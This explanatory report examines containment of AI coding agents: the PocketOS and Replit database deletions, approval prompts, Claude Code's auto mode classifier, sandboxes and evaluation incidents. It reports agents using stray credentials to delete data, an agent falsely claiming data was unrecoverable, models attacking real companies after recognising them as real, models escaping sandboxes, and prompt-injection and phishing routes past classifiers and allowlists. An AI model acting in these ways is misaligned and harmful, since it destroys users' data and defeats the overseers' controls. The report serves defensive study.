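Railway also offers a dedicated connection for AI agents, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the user selects. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". The PocketOS agent did not use that connection, and offering it does not prevent an agent from using a powerful token stored in a file.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this reply a written confession, and it became the best-known part of the story.

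The model generated this reply after the event, in answer to an accusing question. A model has no stored record of why it produced an earlier command. If the question came in the same session, the model could read the commands it had issued and any reasoning it had written at the time. In a new session, it would have had only what Crane told it. ServiceNow's interviewer raised this problem with Crane and warns in the article that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened. The warning is correct, although ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and so has a reason to emphasise missing controls.

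Parts of the reply can still serve as evidence. Anyone with the rules file can check whether the agent quoted the rules correctly, and the session log records which commands it ran and in what order. The claim that it "guessed" is much harder to check, and the belief that the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one rests largely on that claim. If the agent was not distinguishing between the two at all, a new rule telling it to verify the environment might not help, but a token without delete permission would block the deletion in either case.

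An earlier incident shows that an agent can misjudge whether its own mistake is reversible. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when he had told it not to touch anything. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible and the data was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

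The freeze, like PocketOS's rules, was an instruction that no mechanism enforced. In both cases the data was recovered because the service kept a copy that the agent had not destroyed. Lemkin and Crane also received false information about that copy, Lemkin from the agent and Crane from Railway's screen. An operator who believed either source might have given up, or overwritten data while trying to rebuild. It is therefore better to practise a restore in advance than to rely on the agent that caused the damage to find out what is recoverable.

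Other companies have been less fortunate. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly erased a finished television season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

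### When the instruction disappears

The PocketOS agent apparently had the rules available and did not follow them. An agent can also lose an instruction during a long task, much as a warning tag can fall off a switch during a job. A model's context, the text it can take in at once, is limited, so the surrounding software may cut or summarise earlier material to make room.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, which draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering and a later survey of 80 more practitioners. One interviewee described an agent that had started several thousand sub-agents, each handling part of a task. The sub-agents overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory, which holds the user's own files. Another interviewee described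 an agent that spent nearly an hour getting around a restriction on sending messages. The restriction was more than a written rule, but the agent found a weakness in it.

Some teams knew about such risks and accepted them. One interviewee said everyone knows it is dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". The researchers recommend enforcing high-risk limits below the prompt level by intercepting tool calls, restricting credentials, using sandboxes and requiring explicit human authorisation. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this approach effective.

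That percentage reflects opinions about a bundle of measures, not how often any of them prevents harm. The bundle includes human authorisation, which is partly procedural. The same respondents gave slightly higher ratings to two practices that depend on the agent cooperating. These were writing project knowledge into reusable instructions (83.8%) and having agents pause and ask a person when they lack information (83.5%). Both practices address a different problem, missing knowledge, so the ratings do not contradict each other, but they suggest that builders still expect to rely heavily on text that an agent has to read and follow.

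The interviews also have limits. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, unlike Crane, and all of them described agents they had built or shipped. Each incident rests on a single recollection, and the study did not count how often such incidents happen. One credible case is enough to show that instructions can vanish from an agent's context, but estimating the risk for a typical task would require records of tasks that went well, which are as scarce for agents as they are for permits.

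### Was this an AI failure at all?

Many critics saw the incident as an ordinary lapse in access control. Backup specialists, in podcast notes published on Poddtoppen, blamed backup design, poor handling of credentials and the failure to limit each user or program to the powers it needs. A security executive quoted by IT Security Guru (2026) also called it an access control failure, because an agent that can find a token and call a delete function has privileged access "regardless of what it was told not to do". When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it (Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine). This distinction makes little difference to security, because any program running on that machine could have found the same access.

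People can cause the same kind of loss without an agent. The Railway customer who replaced a production volume in May was a person who made a mistake. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion, and the fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). An engineer at PocketOS could have mistakenly sent the agent's request by hand, and Railway would have carried it out just as quickly.

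The critics are right about the remedy, because every measure that would have prevented the deletion or limited the loss is standard practice that predates language models, and none requires a better-behaved model. Their explanation of the cause is less complete. An engineer whose credential fails in a test environment would probably ask a colleague before searching unrelated files for another one and using it to delete storage. Abdelwahab, whose company had an interest in blaming the agent, similarly says that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. This difference is plausible, but no study in the evidence on PocketOS has measured it.

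The volume of work matters even if agents are no more careless than people. Suppose in one task out of 100,000, whoever is doing the work uses a stray credential to delete something important. A small team that completes 5,000 tasks a year would expect this once in 20 years. If agents let the same team complete 100,000 tasks a year, with the same token in the same file, it would expect one such deletion every year.

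## Approval prompts in Claude Code: what people and classifiers catch

The approval prompt is the AI agent safeguard closest to a permit to work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that uses these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software then stops and waits for the user's answer before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network.

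Claude Code's wait for approval is an engineered control. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", as Anthropic puts it, so the model can't do what the PocketOS agent did and run a command simply by ignoring an instruction. The user's answer, however, is a procedural control.

A permit issuer is supposed to visit the job site before signing, but a Claude Code user may have only a line or two of text to go on. Most of the companies Riley and Weyman studied issued fewer than four permits a day, while approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

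### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic contrasts these prompts with the plans Claude can present before starting a task, which users reject 39% of the time. Users evidently do push back when they have something readable, but many of those rejections are probably edits rather than safety objections, because the menu option for rejecting a plan is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change.

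How often users switch off the checks is better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule approving some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow interpreters such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

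Some of those sessions may have been reasonably safe, since Anthropic recommends the bypass mode for isolated environments such as containers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions ran in one. The pattern still resembles the German factories, where people bypassed the safety guards that got in the way of the job.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said approval prompts defeat the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

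Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace reviewing the prompts, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code.

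Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. A warning campaign therefore looks unlikely to fix the problem by itself, although the finding doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

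### The experiment with 1,053 testers

These survey answers are self-reports, but Anthropic measured behavior directly in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The study then tested auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, on the same commands.

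The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Fatigue may explain the decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly could have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. People also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to tire, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure to catch them.

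The design has several limits, which may bias the results in different directions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, which may have made them more careful. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful. Because the work was unfamiliar, they also lacked a developer's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing which database is live and which files belong to a colleague. The commands were recognisably dangerous even without knowledge of the project, so the test favoured a reviewer that recognises dangerous commands in general.

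Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for people or classifiers, which matters because a reviewer who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. It doesn't say how many different commands it used, either. If the testers saw variations on a few dozen commands, the 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

People have done much better under other conditions. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required.

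Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of them should have been refused, and the participants had no other work to do. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%, and so could the milder actions. The lower figure is therefore best read as what people catch when a danger is rare, described in technical language, and appears while they are busy with something else, which are roughly the normal conditions of working with a coding agent.

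#### Standing rules that put off the decision

A third group in Yan's experiment set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules resemble the standing procedures that Riley and Weyman proposed for familiar jobs.

The design with standing rules gave the weakest protection of the three. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which saved them little attention because those decisions still came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically under an "allow" rule. Yet participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

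### Would a person and a classifier together do better?

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands (910/1,053 × 116/1,053), and together they would have stopped 90.5%.

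If the testers' catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of its 116 misses, or about 16 commands. They caught six, or 5%, which raised the total by 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. The difference looks small only because the testers would have added little in either case. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people as well, so the two layers were not independent. With only six catches, though, a different set of commands could change the result a lot.

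This calculation assumes that the person sees every prompt. Yan's results don't support the idea that showing people only the doubtful cases makes them more attentive. In the remaining group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9%, slightly less than those who saw everything. A session of 18 actions may have been too short for the lighter load to matter.

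### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the mode as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August and is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Each action goes through the same sequence.

1. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or their company has written to deny, allow or ask about particular actions. It suspends "allow" rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.
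2. It approves most read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory without further review. Certain files, such as Claude Code's own settings, get extra protection.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

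The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier can therefore miss relevant context. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't see the earlier list that showed whose job it was.

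When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The hardest cases can therefore go to the user, even though people did worse than the classifier in the experiment. However, a prompt that follows three blocks may get more attention than one in a long series of routine prompts. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues working.

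Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few categories of action, called "hard denies", even at the user's request. The main one is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny is not a hard constraint, because the user can do either of these during the task. It also depends on the classifier recognising that an action belongs to a forbidden category.

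Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to push code until they have reviewed it. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if the software shortens the conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who wants "a hard guarantee" to write a deny rule instead.

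### How often the classifier is wrong

The 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

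The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks, designed to get past the classifier, into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate on ordinary work.

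Another commissioned test tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The classifier can explain little of this result, since the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley (2026) writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher reported successful attacks later that August, in small samples.

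#### When the request leaves the limits unstated

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as cleaning up old files without specifying whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something. Of the actions that went too far and were reviewed, the classifier missed 70%.

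In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on later versions of three companies' agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%.

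For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor anything the tools had returned stated the rule that the action broke, so the checkers could not have known it. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for instance that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and component. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same actions again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

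Riley and Weyman's vague permits had the same defect. If a form describes the job only as "maintenance work", even a conscientious checker has nothing to check it against. The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial descriptions that real users would write. The result also complicates the comparison with human reviewers, because the person who made the request knows the unwritten limits and could in principle spot a breach that no classifier could, provided they read the prompt.

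#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's only comparison of manual approval and auto mode in ordinary use covers sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm in each session was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

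These figures are consistent with auto mode being safer but don't establish it, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto mode ones. The 6.3% would then be about six harmful sessions and the 2.4% about seven, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also chose their mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

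### Does a classifier rank higher than a tired approver?

Auto mode ranks higher than approval prompts in NIOSH's ranking because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, so it works as well on the hundredth command as on the first. The agent also can't skip it by forgetting an instruction. Auto mode removes much of the annoyance that leads people to turn the checks off altogether. A quarter of sessions used to start with the checks off, and for those sessions the alternative to a classifier was often no review at all.

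Manual mode already had the mechanism that holds a command, and auto mode changes who decides whether to release it. An interlock tests a fixed condition, whereas the classifier interprets what the user meant, and its answer can vary. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's default classifier in three separate rounds, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The classifier's 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment is close to the one-in-ten rate that HSE tells designers to assume for a human operator.

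Auto mode therefore mainly automates judgement, and it judges clearly dangerous commands much better than busy people do. That is a good reason to use it in place of routine prompts, but not to treat it as an interlock. The deny rules that run before it are closer to an interlock because they apply a fixed condition in every mode. However, they match a command as written, so an agent may get past them by writing it another way. Restricted credentials and sandboxes avoid that weakness because they don't depend on how the command is worded.

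Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment, and Wu and colleagues found that developers on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types. The advice makes more sense if the review is rare and deliberate. Users can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask about production deployments even in auto mode, so that the prompt stands out from routine work. A company could then test this review as Anthropic did, by occasionally swapping a harmless but obviously wrong command into the prompt and counting how many people stop it.

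## Sandboxes and network limits: what held and what failed at Anthropic

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it can prevent harm even when the model, auto mode's classifier and the user all misjudge the command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains how the company limits its agents in three products and where those limits failed. Anthropic argues that better models fail less often, but that each failure can do more damage as people give agents more access, so it has put most of its effort into limiting the damage. Willison, who often complains that sandboxes come with too little documentation to judge them, welcomed the article.

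### Three ways to contain an agent

On Claude's chat site, code runs in a container, a packaged environment with its own files. Ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so Anthropic adds a protective layer called gVisor between the container and the kernel. Because the code never runs on the user's machine, Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own servers and to protect customers from one another.

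Claude Code works on the developer's own computer, where it needs the developer's files and tools. The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer's files but can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and it cannot use the network.

Claude Cowork does office work for people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on users approving commands. It put the first version inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files, kept separate from the real computer by a program called a hypervisor. The only user files visible inside are Claude's settings folder and the folders the user has chosen to share. Two of the six main protections work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they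 would hold even if the agent took full control inside it.

| Design | What enforces the limit | What the agent can still damage | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (chat site) | gVisor and Anthropic's servers | Files in that session's container | Anthropic, which runs the servers |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The project folder, and more if a command runs outside the sandbox | The user, a standing rule or the auto mode classifier |
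| Sealed virtual machine (Cowork's first version) | The hypervisor, plus controls inside the virtual machine | Shared folders and any services the user connects | No component, though the user chooses what to share |
| Virtual machine for code only (Cowork now) | The hypervisor for code, the desktop application for file tools | Shared folders and any services the user connects | The user or an administrator, through the application |

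Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, because Claude can run most commands inside it without asking. Fewer prompts may keep people more attentive, although Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The stronger argument for the sandbox is that it limits what unreviewed commands can reach, though Anthropic gives no figure for how much it reduces harm.

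### Who can let a command out

Claude Code's sandbox is not a hard constraint by default. A process outside the sandbox starts each command and decides whether to confine it. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get that process to run a command unconfined.

An organisation can turn on a strict mode that blocks these retries, in settings its developers cannot change. But commands on an exclusion list can still run outside the sandbox in strict mode, and developers can add to that list from their personal settings, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Excluded commands still go through the usual permission checks, and Anthropic describes the list as a convenience, not a security boundary.

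The sandbox also covers only part of what Claude Code does. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the sandbox confines shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's built-in file tools, separate tool servers and automatic scripts run outside it. For unattended work with the permission checks off, Anthropic tells users to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

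The designs also differ in what happens when a sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide to the settings by the security firm PromptArmor. This is the opposite of fail-safe design, though an administrator can make the sandbox compulsory. Cowork fails safe because shell commands do not run if its virtual machine is unavailable.

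In Cowork's first version, the agent loop, which is the software that sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls, ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. No process outside the virtual machine could release a command, so neither the agent nor a user clicking "approve" could make one run on the real computer. A hostile prompt could still cause damage in the shared folders. Of the designs that run on a user's machine, this was the closest to a hard constraint.

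### Why Anthropic moved part of Cowork out

Under the sealed design, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved out the local tool servers, which were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and sometimes needed to work with programs on the user's computer.

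Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach. This is true of the code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that reading and writing files and fetching web pages now happen on the user's computer, under the application's own permission system. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* says that in the version for American government agencies, the file tools ask the user before reading or writing outside the shared folders. An agent confined to the virtual machine could not reach those files, but the newer one may need only the user's approval.

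Administrators can close much of this gap by fixing which folders users may share and by blocking individual tools. The trade is also easier to defend because people tend to defeat or abandon a safeguard that stops them from working, as the German factory surveys found.

Separating the loop from the code can even improve security if the credentials are kept away from the code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* gives this as one reason for the same split in its hosted agents. Before the split, code written by the model ran next to the customer's credentials.

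### Routes the limits did not cover

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that involved code running too early. When a developer opened a new project, Claude Code acted on settings stored in the folder before asking whether to trust it, so an attacker who had written those settings could run code before the developer answered. A consent prompt that arrives late is as useless as the permits Riley and Weyman found, which people had completed after the job started. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the developer's answer before acting on a project's settings.

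#### An allowed destination

Cowork limits network access with an allowlist, a list of addresses that code may contact. The list included Anthropic's own service, because Cowork cannot work without it. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that hostile instructions could use this permitted address to send a user's files to an attacker's account (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The network check had correctly matched the address to the list and let the files through.

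The allowlist limited which addresses a program could send data to, but not what the program could do there. Anthropic's service answers questions from programs and also stores files for anyone with an account, so allowing its address for one purpose allowed it for both. Railway's tokens had the same weakness in the PocketOS case, since they limited which projects an agent could reach but not whether it could delete them. Anthropic now advises treating each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function available at that address.

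Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. The check had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This closes the route through Anthropic's service, but a company that adds a file-sharing site to its own allowlist has to consider whether that site opens a similar route.

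An allowlist may also cover only part of an agent's traffic. In the government version, it applies to shell commands, package downloads and web page fetches, but not to web searches or to connectors, which link Claude to services such as Microsoft 365. Searches and connectors have separate controls, so a security reviewer who checked only the allowlist would overestimate how much it blocks.

#### The phishing exercise

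In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee could be tricked into attacking the company. The researcher sent a friendly request to run a prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine work, but it also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

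The 96% applies to one successful prompt, not to phishing in general. With only 25 runs, the true rate for that prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The result is still informative because it shows why the model-level defences failed. They check for actions the user did not ask for, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it.

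Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have prevented the theft. A network limit could have blocked the transfer, or a file limit could have kept the credentials out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox provides only the network limit by default. Commands in the sandbox can read credential files unless someone lists those files for protection, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list. If the files are unlisted and the user allows an address that accepts uploads, the sandbox may not stop the credentials from leaving.

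#### Keeping the key outside

Claude Code can also let the agent sign in to a service without holding the key. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key on requests to approved addresses. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a weaker token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

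Keeping a credential in a proxy protects against theft but not misuse. If a proxy had held PocketOS's token and added it to every request to Railway, the agent could not have copied the token but could still have deleted the database.

Anthropic found that standard components such as hypervisors and gVisor were dependable across its products, while the parts it built around them failed. It attributes this difference to the years other people have spent attacking and repairing the standard components. This record is a good reason not to write a new sandbox from scratch, but it is weaker evidence that the hypervisor would survive a determined attack, because attackers with an easier route had little reason to attack it.

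### Test environments that were not sealed

A more serious failure came to light in July 2026. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models run without some of the safeguards in the released products, so safety depends heavily on the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments.

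Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, at three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. We can't calculate a failure rate for sandboxes from these numbers, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had an open connection. The fault went unnoticed for months, and an open network path, like a stuck shutdown valve, may stay undetected until something uses it.

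The prompt worked like a permit that records a valve as closed when it is open. It may have made the mistake worse, because models that encountered real systems could treat them as part of the simulation. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. After further study, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and dismissed strong evidence that the targets were real.

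When the network limits failed, the models did not reliably stop themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. A research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that session from various points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

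Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to keep API keys outside it. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OSHA similarly requires workers to verify that equipment is isolated before they start work on it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured.

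Anthropic also added live monitors that can stop a run, and in its tests they reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which read the model's reasoning afterward, missed one incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier, although that classifier would have blocked only two of the three incidents tested.

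### Agents that try to escape

The Claude models in these incidents reached the internet without having to break anything, unlike several of OpenAI's models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that those models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found that models had used misconfigured sandboxes, but found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside systems.

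*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 18 test scenarios in which a model tries to break out of a container, with a virtual machine around the container for safety. Advanced models could reliably escape when the container had a common configuration mistake, such as excessive privileges. The largest models also solved some harder scenarios, but none solved the hardest, which AISI estimates would take an expert one to two hours. Models did better with more computing time.

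Every successful escape in AISI's tests used a previously disclosed vulnerability. This suggests that configuring systems carefully and installing updates promptly remove many escape routes, though the OpenAI incident shows that they do not remove all of them. AISI's results concern containers, so they don't include a success rate for escapes from virtual machines, which Anthropic describes as the strongest separation it offers.

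Tests of commercial products suggest that failures come more from a sandbox's settings and surroundings than from the sandbox itself. The security firm Pluto Security found that the network controls on Anthropic's hosted agents held up, but that the default setting allows unrestricted internet access. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, researchers at the security firm Pillar Security got past the limits of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity without breaking their sandboxes. Neither result gives a probability of failure, because security researchers look for any route that works and do not sample ordinary use.

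*Airlock* (2026), from Imperial College London, describes a stronger design that gives each agent's virtual machine a second one to handle all its contact with the network and storage. Hardware protects each machine separately, so the limits should hold even if the agent takes over its own machine. In the researchers' tests, the design slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15%. It cut network capacity for large transfers by half or more, which they expect to matter little for typical tasks.

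### What containment costs

The most obvious drawback of a sandbox is lost capability, since an agent cannot work on files it cannot reach. Anthropic reduces this loss in Cowork by letting users share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting would prevent an agent from deleting the folder's files, though the agent could presumably still ruin a document by overwriting it.

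Isolation also hides the agent from security staff. The software many companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The closed guards in German factories similarly blocked the view of fitters who needed to watch the machine. According to Anthropic, Cowork's activity does not appear in its audit logs either. Administrators can export event records, but Anthropic accepts that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between confining an agent more tightly and being able to see an attack as it happens.

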